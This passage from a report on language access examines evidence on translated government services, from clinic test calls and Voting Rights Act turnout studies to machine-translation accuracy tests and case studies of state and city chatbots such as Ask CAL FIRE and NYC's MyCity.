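The last column is a rough estimate that multiplies the two success rates. It assumes that success at the second stage is independent of success at the first, which may not be true. But it shows how gaps accumulate when a patient has to get through one office to reach another. The same could happen to a SNAP recipient if a chatbot misunderstands her question and then transfers her to a phone line with a long queue for Spanish speakers.

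Of the 586 calls made to clinics in Spanish and Mandarin, 291 failed because of language. In 151 of these, staff answered the opening question with "no" or hung up. Another 110 ended when an automated menu required input without giving instructions in the caller's language. In the other 30, the clinic connected an interpreter, but the caller got no further help. Better software could have prevented the phone menu failures, which made up more than a third of the 291.

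English-speaking callers also failed in 39 percent of clinic calls, often because they reached a voicemail that didn't answer their question or spent more than half an hour on hold. Without English calls for comparison, a tester might have blamed all the failures on language. The tests may also overstate how many patients eventually go without care, because real patients often have a doctor's referral or a bilingual relative who can call for them. But if a patient has to rely on a relative to call a cancer clinic, the hospital has not given her the language help it owes her.

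### Test emails and the effect of a name

A Spanish-speaking caller may get worse service because staff can't understand her or because they are less willing to help someone they take to be Latino. An experiment with local election officials isolates the second cause. Faller, Nathan and White (2014) emailed two questions about voting to more than 7,000 officials in 48 states, randomly assigning the sender either a Latino name or a non-Latino white name.

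Local election officials were significantly less likely to answer inquiries from people with Latino names, according to EVIC's *New article asks if there is bias in service provision from LEOs*, a summary from an elections research center at Reed College. Since the names varied but the language did not, a language barrier cannot explain the difference. Part of the gap in test calls may therefore be prejudice, which better translation would not fix. A study could separate the effects of prejudice and language barriers by adding callers who have Latino names but speak fluent English.

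Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the website audit. But like the test calls, it measures how well an office serves people, and cannot show whether a legal duty would improve that service.

### Comparing places on either side of a legal threshold

A simple comparison of places that have a language duty with places that don't would mix the effect of the law with the effects of other differences between them. Places with a duty usually have it because many residents speak another language, and they tend to differ in income, age and politics too.

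Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act offers a way around this, because it requires bilingual election help only above a population threshold. Suppose Spanish-speaking LEP citizens make up 5.1 percent of voting-age citizens in one county and 4.9 percent in another, that both counties have fewer than 10,000 of them, and that both meet the law's illiteracy test. Only the first county must provide Spanish ballots, although the two populations are almost the same. The Census Bureau makes the calculation, so neither county can choose which side of the threshold it falls on.

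Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. They plot turnout against the population share, fit one line to the places below the threshold and another to the places above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. If the first line reaches 40 percent turnout there and the second starts at 43 percent, the estimated effect is three percentage points. The method assumes that nothing else that affects turnout changes abruptly at the same point. It estimates the effect for places near the threshold, which may differ from the effect in Los Angeles or Miami.

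Hopkins (2011), in *Translating into Votes*, applied this design to a national survey of Latinos and to returns from California's 1998 primary, and found that Spanish-language help raised turnout among citizens who speak little English. Barreto and Casillas (2025), in *The Effects of Section 203 Language Access Coverage*, put his estimate at 6 to 11 percent. The increase appeared among the people the law is supposed to help. If fluent English speakers had shown the same increase, something other than translation would probably have caused it.

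The help may have changed votes as well as turnout. The 1998 ballot included a measure to end bilingual education, and support for it was markedly lower in heavily Spanish-speaking neighborhoods that had Spanish-language help. The abstract of a 2010 version of *Translating into Votes* also mentions "hints of backlash" in non-Hispanic white precincts. A duty to serve one group can affect how others vote, although the evidence of backlash seems tentative.

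Fraga and Merseth (2016), in *Examining the Causal Impact of the Voting Rights Act Language Minority Provisions*, used individual voter records from 1,465 counties and municipalities in the 2012 election. The abstract reports that just above the coverage threshold, registration was higher among Latinos, but turnout was higher only among Asian Americans, so the two groups seem to have responded at different stages.

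Barreto and Casillas put these effects at 14 to 16 percent for Latino registration and 15 to 18 percentage points for Asian American turnout. These figures need caution because Barreto and Casillas describe them as changes between 2006 and 2012, whereas Fraga and Merseth compared places within a single election. A 15-point effect also seems too large to come from translated ballots alone. If a third of a group's citizens had limited English and only they responded, their turnout would have to rise by 45 points. Either the true effect is smaller, or the law also works in other ways, perhaps by prompting community groups to organize or by making people feel that the election office wants them to vote.

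### Weaker comparisons, and places that ignore the duty

In their own study, Barreto and Casillas compared 183 counties that had to offer Spanish under the 2016 list with other counties in the same states, without using the threshold. They gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones. Between the 2016 and 2020 elections, Latino turnout rose over 3 percentage points more in the covered counties. In a similar comparison of 19 counties that had to offer Asian languages, the difference for Asian American and Pacific Islander voters was over 6 points.

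These results are less convincing than those of the threshold studies. Latinos with limited English averaged about 8.5 percent in the covered counties and 1 percent in the others, so similar counties must have been scarce, and weighting can't make up for that. Some covered counties had also provided Spanish for years already. A duty in force in both elections can't easily explain a change between them, unless compliance improved or the duty's effects build up slowly. Barreto and Casillas suggest that long-standing coverage made their estimates smaller than earlier ones, and they may be right.

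A small comparison in Idaho found the opposite. In 2018, Lincoln County had to offer Spanish ballots and three neighboring counties with similar Latino populations did not. Gabe Osterhout found that turnout rose by 5 percent in Lincoln County and by 6 to 9 percent in the others. This is very weak evidence against the law, because it covers only four counties and counts all voters, most of whom were not Latino. A substantial rise among the few voters who needed Spanish could have barely changed the total.

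Political scientist Michael Jones-Correa checked jurisdictions that Section 203 covers and found that a third failed to provide the translated materials or bilingual help the law required. One in four had nobody present who could help in the required language. However, Barreto and Casillas cite research that found high compliance, so the true rate is uncertain and may have changed over time.

The threshold studies measure the effect of having the duty, whether or not officials carry it out, so when compliance is poor, their results may understate the effect of the language help itself. Suppose the duty raised turnout by 3 points on average, but a third of covered places did nothing and saw no change. Turnout in the places that did provide help would then have risen by 4.5 points on average. Better enforcement could therefore raise turnout without any change to the law.

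### Why test calls and turnout studies seem to disagree

The turnout studies suggest that language duties work, and the hospital calls are compatible with that finding. Nearly all hospitals take money from Medicare or Medicaid and must therefore give patients with limited English meaningful access, yet most of the Spanish and Mandarin calls failed. Unlike threshold studies, test calls don't measure how much difference a duty makes, only how good the service is under it. Without the duty, hospitals might have served these callers even worse.

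The duties also differ in how specific they are. Section 203 requires particular materials in particular languages, while a hospital need only take reasonable steps, which gives the person answering the phone much less guidance. The website audit fits the idea that specific duties are followed more often, since hospitals mostly post the notice that the health rule spells out. But a hospital can post a notice once, while answering calls well takes trained staff every day, so the difficulty of the task may explain the difference in compliance better than the wording of the law does.

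A duty on chatbots could resemble either one. Adding a language button is as easy as posting a notice, but keeping the Spanish answers correct would take continuing work. The turnout studies offer little guidance on that work because the text of a ballot is fixed.

For benefits and health care, the Illinois study of Medicaid renewals comes closest to measuring the same kind of outcome. But it compared people with limited English to other people, rather than agencies with a language duty to agencies without one, so it cannot show how much such a duty would have reduced the loss of coverage.

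The SNAP bilingual rule could support a better study, because its main duties begin at about 100 households per office. Researchers could compare renewal rates for Vietnamese speakers at offices just above and just below that number. They would need to know how each state counted households, since an office that wanted to avoid the duty might report 95 instead of 105. They would also have to exclude states that already provide Vietnamese everywhere, since the threshold makes no difference there.

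## Controlled tests of machine translation and multilingual answers

A chatbot that answers in Spanish has to get the answer right and express it accurately in Spanish. Researchers usually test these abilities separately. In a translation test, the software translates an English text, and graders check whether the translation means the same thing. If the English text gives the SNAP parent the wrong renewal date, a translation that repeats the wrong date passes. In an answering test, the software answers the same question in several languages, and graders check whether each answer is correct. Most translation tests come from hospitals, while answering tests mostly cover medicine and elections.

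### Early tests of Google Translate

Hospitals were an obvious place to start testing machine translation because emergency staff were already using Google Translate to write discharge instructions. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues in which professional translators found inaccuracies in 8 percent of Spanish translations and 19 percent of Chinese ones. They judged 2 percent of the Spanish translations and 8 percent of the Chinese ones potentially harmful.

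Taira and colleagues then tested Google's translations of 20 common instructions into seven languages. Bilingual volunteers from outside health care explained in English what they thought each translation meant. The translations kept the original meaning 94 percent of the time in Spanish, 90 percent in Tagalog, 83 percent in Korean, 82 percent in Chinese, 78 percent in Vietnamese, 68 percent in Farsi and 55 percent in Armenian. Several of these languages had only two volunteers, so their percentages are rough.

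One Armenian translation contained an instruction to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain, which nobody would follow. A mistake in a Chinese translation was more dangerous because it was easier to believe. The English instruction was to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, because the patient's level was too high. The translation replaced "Coumadin" with "soybean", so a patient could give up soybeans and keep taking the drug.

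These tests ended in early 2020, before today's language models, but research of that age influenced the human-review rule for health programs. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* noted that HHS's proposal cited a 2018 review of systems tested between 2006 and 2016. The case for the rule now depends on how newer tools perform, though the age of the evidence doesn't make the rule wrong.

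### Newer tools against professional translators

The most careful comparison comes from Seattle Children's Hospital. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had given to real families and divided them into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated every section. Other professional translators then graded the translations without knowing which came from the software. They looked for errors that could delay or impair a child's care or cause harm, such as "test tube" in place of "nasogastric tube".

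| Language | Sections with such an error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with at least one: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

*Figures from Martos and colleagues, rounded.*

In Spanish, the software did about as well as the professionals. The difference for whole instructions, eight sets against four, could easily be chance. In the other three languages, the software did far worse. But the professionals also made many errors, and more than half of their Chinese instructions had at least one that could affect care. A rule requiring a chatbot's Chinese to be free of serious errors would therefore set a higher standard than this hospital's professionals met.

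Azure AI Translator is built only for translation and is not a large language model, so the table is a better guide to website translation widgets than to chatbots that use language models. The hospital had also briefly tried an OpenAI language model on two instructions per language. Its language staff preferred Azure, and its technology managers worried that a language model might make things up.

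Language models have done well in Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model, translate 100 sets of instructions from a Boston hospital. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters graded the translations. The average score for severity of errors was 5.0 on a five-point scale, where 5 is best. One reviewer objected to "conmoción cerebral" as a translation of "concussion", but the team accepted it after review as one of several correct terms.

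That is an impressive result for a model that is now old. However, with no serious errors in 100 documents, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 percent. The team had also refined its instructions to the model on other documents from the same hospital, so an agency that used the same model without similar refinement might do worse.

Results in other languages are less reassuring. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, describes a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated more than 90 percent of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89 percent correctly and Google about 80 percent, and up to 6 percent of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. Russian has plenty of training text, so a shortage of it probably doesn't fully explain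 the lower accuracy.

### Haitian Creole and automatic scoring

Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text for a model to learn from. Haitian Creole is one such language, and until recently AI translated it badly. In a 2024 study, ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models may have closed the gap. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 medical documents into eight languages and back into English. A program then scored how close each result was in meaning to the original, with scores near 1 indicating almost the same meaning. Haitian Creole averaged 0.955 and Spanish 0.954.

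No person graded these translations, which is a serious weakness. The score covers a long text, so a leaflet with one wrong dose could still score very well. Translating back can also hide a mistake, because a capable model may recover the intended meaning of a garbled sentence. When another program compared the translations with professional ones, low-resource languages scored lower than high-resource ones (0.837 against 0.879). The documents were polished public texts on cancer and vaccines, and the models may have been trained on published translations of them.

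In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested language models on two West African languages, using both human graders and software to assess the translations. The graders gave translations into Hausa between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, but those into Fongbe only 1.0 to 2.2. One widely used automatic measure rated nearly all texts within each language as almost identical, so it could barely distinguish good translations from bad. Anyaegbuna and colleagues relied mainly on a different measure, but it also compares numerical summaries of meaning, so it may have the same weakness. The gap between Hausa and Fongbe also means that an agency can't assume a model is good at Haitian Creole because it is good at another low-resource language.

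An agency also can't rely on a developer's list of supported languages. For *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026), researchers asked small and medium-sized open models to write short stories. All of them wrote coherent English, but most, including some that supposedly supported Haitian Creole, managed only a few coherent sentences in it. The larger versions the researchers could run had similar trouble. An agency might choose an open model because it can run on the agency's own computers, which keeps residents' data private, but the resulting chatbot could be useless to Haitian Creole speakers.

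### Legal and benefits text

Tests on benefits text are much rarer than tests on medical text. U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that helps governments with technology, worked with New Jersey's labor department on AI translations of unemployment insurance text into Spanish. Its *AI translation assistants for unemployment insurance benefits* (2024) reports an "accuracy rating" above 90 percent and adds that 11 Spanish speakers from six countries noticed very little difference from expert translations. According to the group's *How New Jersey is using generative AI to scale their human-centered approach*, the figure means that the AI text was 90 percent similar in overall quality to expert work, so it does not mean that nine out of ten statements were correct.

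In one of the project's own examples, the English text warned workers that if their employer fired them for misconduct, they might be unable to collect "unemployment benefits" for a while. The AI's Spanish version said only "beneficios" ("benefits"), and a human editor put back "de desempleo" ("unemployment"). A fired worker who also gets food assistance might have thought from the AI's version that she would lose that too. The Spanish is fluent and nearly complete, so the omission would barely lower a general quality score.

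Legal terms cause a different problem in low-resource languages. *Towards English* (2026) covers machine translation of legal text into Mizo, a language of northeastern India. In 22 percent of passages with legal terms, the software left an English word in place where a human translator had used a Mizo one. In 8 percent, it replaced an English term that the human had kept. The software's automatic scores were highest on passages full of abbreviations and names of laws, which it could copy, although copied English doesn't help someone who can't read English.

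### The same question in different languages

A chatbot can give Spanish speakers wrong answers even if its translation is perfect. For Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, journalists and researchers asked five leading models of 2024 the same 25 questions an Arizona voter might have, in English and Spanish. Fact-checkers found inaccurate information in 43 percent of the English answers and 52 percent of the Spanish ones. With only 125 answers in each language, the gap could be due to chance.

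The content of the errors is better evidence that language mattered. One question was about "federal only" voters, an Arizona term for people who haven't documented their citizenship and so can vote only in federal elections. Asked in Spanish, Meta's Llama 3 described voting in Mexico, and Claude 3 Opus told the user to contact the election authorities in her country or region, with Mexico and Venezuela as examples. Both models also got the question wrong in English, but those answers were about the United States. A state can largely prevent this mistake by telling its chatbot which state it serves.

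A small language gap can also mean that a tool performs poorly in both languages. AfricTivistes, a network of African online activists, put 14 questions about Senegal's 2024 elections to five chatbots. They found errors in 41 percent of the French answers and 47 percent of the Wolof ones, a difference of about four answers out of 70.

Newer models do much better, at least in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on the same medical questions in nine languages, after two medical experts had checked and corrected each translation. On questions with fixed answer options, the models' average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in Spanish, German and Portuguese than in English, 6.5 points lower in Chinese, 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

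These averages combine models with very different results. The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in the three lower-resource languages (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) than in the other six. For Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, the difference was 26.8 points. An agency's choice of model could therefore affect accuracy more than which of these languages a resident speaks.

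*HealMed* also reports that when experts corrected machine-translated questions, the models' scores in Zulu changed by an average of 5.8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. That is larger than the language gap for the best models. An agency that machine-translates an English test without having experts correct it could therefore miss a real gap or report a false one.

When *HealMed*'s models wrote their own answers, GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 out of 5 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, but an AI model graded those answers, and AI graders can miss problems. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a project on refugees' questions in which linguists found differences in tone and empathy between languages in 241 cases, while an AI grader found them in 159. The grader never reported uncertainty, though the linguists were often unsure.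 Respond Crisis Translation supplies human translators and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it has published the ratings for others to check.

### Refusals and consistency

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer in one language but not another. In *HealMed*, the 2024 model GPT-4o refused none of the open-ended questions in English, but 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2 percent in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused only two of 3,600 questions across all nine languages.

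Refusals can also protect people. In the refugee project, one prompt came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor. In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to suggest herbal remedies and urged the person to get medical care. It never refused in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish, and it listed herbs in every non-English run. All the models in the project did worse outside English, with the largest gaps in Kurdish and Pashto. The models date from 2025 or earlier, however, and Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), which describes the data, cautions that the human graders did not always fully verify names and laws.

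Other researchers measure whether a model gives the same answer in every language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) used Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with few speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the votes, while a model from the French company Mistral did so on 50 percent. Mistral's model also refused to answer 42 percent of the Romansh questions. The questions are matters of opinion, so the test does not measure accuracy. Still, a person asking about benefits would have good reason to distrust a tool whose answers changed with the language.

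Consistency across languages is not enough, though, because the answers can all be wrong or incomplete. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) included a factual question about whether Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency. The expected answer was yes, but Claude Opus 4.6 answered no in all seven languages tested. A chatbot would be just as consistent if it gave every parent the August 31 date but left out the mid-August deadline.

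### Languages and dialects that the tests miss

None of these tests covered Hmong or any Indigenous language of the Americas, so they offer no basis for trusting a chatbot in Mixteco, for example. An agency may not even notice that people need service in such a language. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) reports that Guatemalan patients who speak Mayan languages often ask for Spanish interpreters because they are easier to get, even though the patients misunderstand some of what the interpreters say. If these patients also choose Spanish when using a chatbot, its records will count them as Spanish speakers, and a test of its Spanish will not detect their difficulties.

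The tests also use tidy, standard language. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to an emergency call center that had introduced AI translation for texts. The software could read Nepali only in its traditional Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. A Nepali-speaking colleague who tried it wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. A high test score on standard written Nepali would have been almost useless for predicting how well the tool would work there.

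### Why a high average can hide serious errors

In the Seattle study, about a quarter of the software's Spanish instructions had at least one error that could affect a child's care. The Spanish still averaged 4.66 out of 5 for severity of errors (higher is better) because most sections were fine, but a family has to follow the whole document.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot if most of the questions it gets are easy. Suppose residents ask it 100 questions in Spanish, 95 about matters such as office hours and five about renewal deadlines. If it gets all the easy ones right and three of the five deadlines wrong, it is 97 percent accurate overall but 40 percent accurate on deadlines, where a wrong answer could make someone lose their benefits. An agency should therefore count serious errors separately, and in each language.

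### Why general tests say little about one state's rules

A model that can pass a medical exam in Spanish may still not know how Kansas runs SNAP. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino gives the example of a person who wants to know whether having some savings rules out food assistance. The answer depends on whether the person's state has adopted an obscure policy option. A model that gives the general federal rule may be wrong for that person, who may then give up before talking to anyone.

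Tests on SNAP have produced lower scores than the best models get on medical questions. In June 2026, the top model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7 percent of questions correctly. Vals AI has since retired the test as saturated, so that figure may understate what newer models can do. In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot built for caseworkers correctly answered 85 percent of 770 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. That test was in English, and none of the multilingual experiments above used a single state's benefit rules. There is therefore little direct evidence of how much accuracy a SNAP chatbot loses in Spanish, though the best current models may lose only a few points if the medical results carry over.

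Gosciak and colleagues also tested how wrong answers affect people who know the subject. They gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles a test on SNAP, some with chatbot suggestions and some without. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 percent right, and those with suggestions that were at least 96 percent accurate got 76 percent. But when a suggestion was wrong on an easy question, caseworkers' accuracy fell by two-thirds. If a wrong answer can mislead trained caseworkers about rules they would otherwise get right, a parent has little chance of catching it.

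A chatbot may also give a wrong answer because it never finds the right page. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) tested search software on 25 needs that people bring to benefits agencies. Questions in official language shared 63 percent of their key words with the correct passage, but questions in everyday language shared only 11 percent, because people type "food stamps" or "daycare" where the agency uses a program's full name. With a short handwritten list linking everyday words to official ones, the right passage appeared in the top five results for 80 percent of everyday questions, up from 44 percent. Keyword search would have even more trouble matching a Spanish question to an English page, since they have hardly any words in common. Adding Spanish terms to such a list would be cheap and would probably help.

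## Government chatbots in use

In Rutgers University's review of SNAP websites, the closest thing to a field test of how benefits chatbots handle Spanish, only four of 11 chatbots worked in the language. The other seven belonged to Arkansas, Missouri, Montana, New Mexico, Ohio, South Carolina and Tennessee. New Mexico's inclusion is surprising because few states have a larger share of Spanish speakers. Montana's chatbot was the only one that could screen people for eligibility, and it did so only in English.

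The researchers reviewed each site by hand and built their categories from what they saw, according to Rutgers University. They noted how easy each chatbot was to find, which languages it supported, whether it distinguished between similar questions, and what it told users about privacy. The New Jersey State Policy Lab reports that some chatbots answered equally well in English and Spanish, while others did worse in Spanish. The lab's summary doesn't list failures by state, so an official in Kansas couldn't use it to tell whether the Kansas chatbot needs fixing.

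English speakers had trouble too. Most of the chatbots didn't answer detailed questions and instead gave a general message about SNAP, with links to pages in English. This was a bigger problem for Spanish speakers who couldn't read English, because they couldn't look for the answer on those pages.

Newer software would probably reduce this problem, especially if it can look things up and ask what the user means. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 36.6 percent of Vals AI's SNAP questions by itself and 68.1 percent when it could search the web and hold a longer conversation.

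A state without a chatbot may still expose people to bad translation. New Jersey's SNAP site had no chatbot for residents as of August 2026. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Working Toward an Equitable Chatbot for NJ SNAP Services* (2025) describes a site written only in English that sends everyone else to Google's translation service, which produces inconsistent and confusing text. The researchers' prototype chatbot aims for eighth-grade vocabulary and lets users trace each answer to a passage on the state's site. Being able to trace answers is a good safeguard for English speakers but helps Spanish speakers much less, because the passages are in English.

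### A Spanish option that spoke English

In the summer of 2025, Maya Edwards and her husband called the Washington State Department of Licensing about his driver's license. He is bilingual, but the wait for someone who spoke English was long, so he pressed 2 for Spanish. An automated voice then spoke to him in English with a strong Spanish accent (Attanasio, 2026, *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English*, Associated Press). When an AP reporter tried the line the following February, the voice announced a wait of less than "tres" minutes. It used Spanish only for numbers, so a caller who needed Spanish had to follow instructions in English.

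Callers who pressed 2 for Spanish on a Washington state agency's phone line heard English in a Spanish accent. Amazon provided the platform for the line, which the agency had expanded to ten languages. AP journalists reproduced the voice with Amazon's text-to-speech software by choosing "Lucia", a voice that imitates the Spanish of Spain. The system had probably switched to a Spanish voice but kept the English script. The agency attributed the fault to a configuration change by its own staff, according to StateScoop's *Washington state agency removes AI with Spanish-accented English from phone system*. One test call to the Spanish option would have revealed the problem, but grading the software's translations would not have, since callers never heard them.

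Edwards first posted a video of the call on TikTok on July 29, 2025, and hardly anyone noticed. The fault was still there in February, so she posted the video again. Carrillo-Casas (2026) reported in *Washington state couple seeks licensing help in Spanish* that this time it drew more than 1.8 million views. Local reporters then called the line and found that the other language options were also in English. The Spanish option had been broken for almost seven months in a state where about 263,000 Spanish speakers have limited English, and some of them very likely called during that time.

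The same video of this fault was ignored in July and became national news in February, so publicity is a poor measure of how often these tools fail. It also favors failures like this one, which was funny and which English speakers could hear at once. A wrong deadline given in fluent Vietnamese is not funny, and few reporters could spot it. Reporters also have little reason to write about a Spanish phone line that works.

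The agency apologized and said at the end of February that it had fixed the problem. But StateScoop reported that the agency had removed the foreign-language options altogether, and that the English menu sometimes sent callers in a loop. A spokesman had said earlier that the agency would test every language and restart the service once it ran smoothly. Callers lost little when the broken Spanish option disappeared, but they would lose much more if the agency decided that restoring ten languages wasn't worth the risk of another embarrassment.

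### Seventy languages and a test team of four

In May 2025, California's fire agency, CAL FIRE, launched the chatbot Ask CAL FIRE to provide wildfire resources and emergency information. California Governor's Office's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025) advertised "quick, reliable answers". The company Citibot built the chatbot, drawing on the agency's websites, and is to host it through 2027.

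Reporters from the news organization CalMatters got unreliable answers when they asked the chatbot basic questions. When asked who issues evacuation orders, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes didn't know, according to The Markup's *California’s fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). It could not answer "What can you help me with?" It also gave outdated figures on how much of a fire crews had contained and inconsistent advice about what to pack for an evacuation, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *California’s wildfire chatbot prompts fire protection concerns*. Some of these errors would be serious during a fire in any language.

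Before the launch, a CAL FIRE official and his team of about four people tested the chatbot by submitting questions they expected from the public. That team could not have checked 70 languages properly. Even 20 questions in each would have produced 1,400 answers, and judging them would have required people who knew the subject and could read each language. The figure of 70 therefore counts the languages the software could produce and is very weak evidence of what the agency knew to be correct.

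Testing each question once would also have missed some of the problems the reporters found. If a chatbot answers a question correctly half the time, a tester who asks it once has an even chance of missing the error. After the launch, the team read through the public's questions to find ones the chatbot should have been able to answer. This was sensible, but members of the public had already received the bad answers. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho argued that the evaluation should have come before the release.

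California has since taken more care with AskCA, a general assistant for state services. According to the California Governor's Office (2026), the state tested an early prototype with more than 140 fire recovery leaders and survivors of the Altadena wildfire, and with a dozen job seekers at a state job fair. Experts from across state government help correct the answers. In September 2026, the state began looking for members of the public to test the next version.

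Volunteer testers must be California residents and at least 18. Some will speak Spanish because California has so many Spanish speakers, but perhaps none will speak Hmong or Mixteco. People with limited English are also less likely to hear about a call for testers, particularly if it goes out in English, so the state would have to recruit them deliberately.

### New York City's illegal advice

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform in 2023 to help small business owners. According to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found in 2024 that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. It also told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances.

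Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024) that the city kept the chatbot online. Officials had praised its accuracy at a public panel that March. Once the errors came out, the mayor's chief adviser compared it to the online map service MapQuest, which also made mistakes early on and got better, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). The comparison works poorly for legal advice because a driver on the wrong road soon finds out, while an employer who takes workers' tips may not learn that this is illegal until a worker sues.

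The MyCity chatbot's mistakes were about the law, and better translation would not have fixed them. The case therefore provides little evidence about language access, though it is good evidence that an agency needs to check a chatbot's English answers before paying anyone to check its answers in other languages.

The wider MyCity website accepted applications for child care assistance in more than 10 languages, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. A form has fixed text, so it is much easier to offer in ten languages than a chatbot.

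In January 2026, almost two years after the errors became public, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to end the chatbot, mainly presenting this as a way to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) noted that he put its cost at around half a million dollars and that the city had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on building its foundations. The whole MyCity project had cost $100 million, and the New York City Comptroller (2026) concluded that the city had managed both the project and its contractors poorly. If a city struggles to supervise a contractor's work in English, it is unlikely to supervise work in other languages, such as Korean, any better.

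Washington's agency pulled its language options within days of a viral video, while New York kept a chatbot with well-documented legal errors for almost two years. Neither seems to have had a rule for deciding when a tool was bad enough to withdraw.

### Tools that may have widened access

In March 2023 Minnesota's Driver and Vehicle Services division introduced a virtual assistant that answers questions in English, Spanish, Hmong and Somali, using Google's translation technology. Minnesota IT Services' *Revamping Access* (2023), the state's submission to a national awards program, presents the assistant as part of a broader language access project and traces it to the governor's 2019 order on equity. In the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Department of Public Safety launches multilingual virtual assistant* (2023), Bob Jacobson, the state's public safety commissioner, said that even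 English speakers often struggle to deal with the division and that speaking another language makes it harder.

*Can AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Crack the Language Barrier?* (Davidson, 2024) describes the assistant as the first state assistant for driver services to translate into Hmong and Somali. Offering these languages benefited people whom most government websites ignore, but it was also somewhat risky. In the Seattle hospital study a few years later, a different company's software did far worse in Somali than in any other language.

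Besides its assistant, Minnesota offers help through the Department of Public Safety's *Multilingual Resource Center*, which lists a phone number for requesting an interpreter, email addresses for help in Somali, and several community organizations. Users can reach a person this way, but those who have to find a web page and then call are more likely to give up than those the assistant connects directly.

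Davidson obtained data on the assistant's use through public records requests. Agencies seldom publish such data by language, let alone data on the accuracy of the answers, so successes are hard to confirm. A correct answer to a Somali speaker's question about her license doesn't make the news, and may appear in the agency's statistics only as one more conversation. Even a large number of conversations in Somali would be ambiguous, because people may be asking again after an answer that made no sense.

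The best evidence of better results comes from New Jersey, where unemployment insurance staff have had an AI translation assistant since April 2024. State officials say it translates three times faster than a person. Slator's *New Jersey shares AI translation tool materials with other states* reports that U.S. Digital Response, the nonprofit behind the project, credits its methods with cutting application times by 80 percent. The nonprofit also reports that Spanish speakers now complete their applications at the same rate as English speakers.

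Equal completion rates are a better measure than the number of languages offered, because they show whether people finished the process. But the nonprofit was reporting on its own work, and AI may explain only part of the result. The state had also written a glossary of Spanish terms, and simpler English probably made the forms easier to translate.

A completion rate leaves out everyone who never started an application. Suppose 10,000 English speakers begin an application and 8,000 finish, while 500 Spanish speakers begin and 400 finish. Both groups have a completion rate of 80 percent, even if thousands of eligible Spanish speakers gave up before the first page or never heard of the program.

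### The federal government's new front door

America.gov, the White House's new AI entry point to federal services, could become the most widely used of these tools. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about federal benefits, forms, fees and deadlines. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led its development with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

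Users can speak their questions in English, Spanish or French. French is an odd choice for reaching people with limited English, because it is not among the seven languages they most commonly speak. Typed questions may well work in more languages, since the underlying models can write in dozens. But people who cannot read or type easily in their own language depend on the voice option.

Users can upload a PDF that an agency has sent them and ask questions about it, which could help people with limited English a great deal. A Spanish speaker who gets a letter in English about her Social Security benefits could ask what it says and when she has to reply. Until now, she might have needed a bilingual relative for that.

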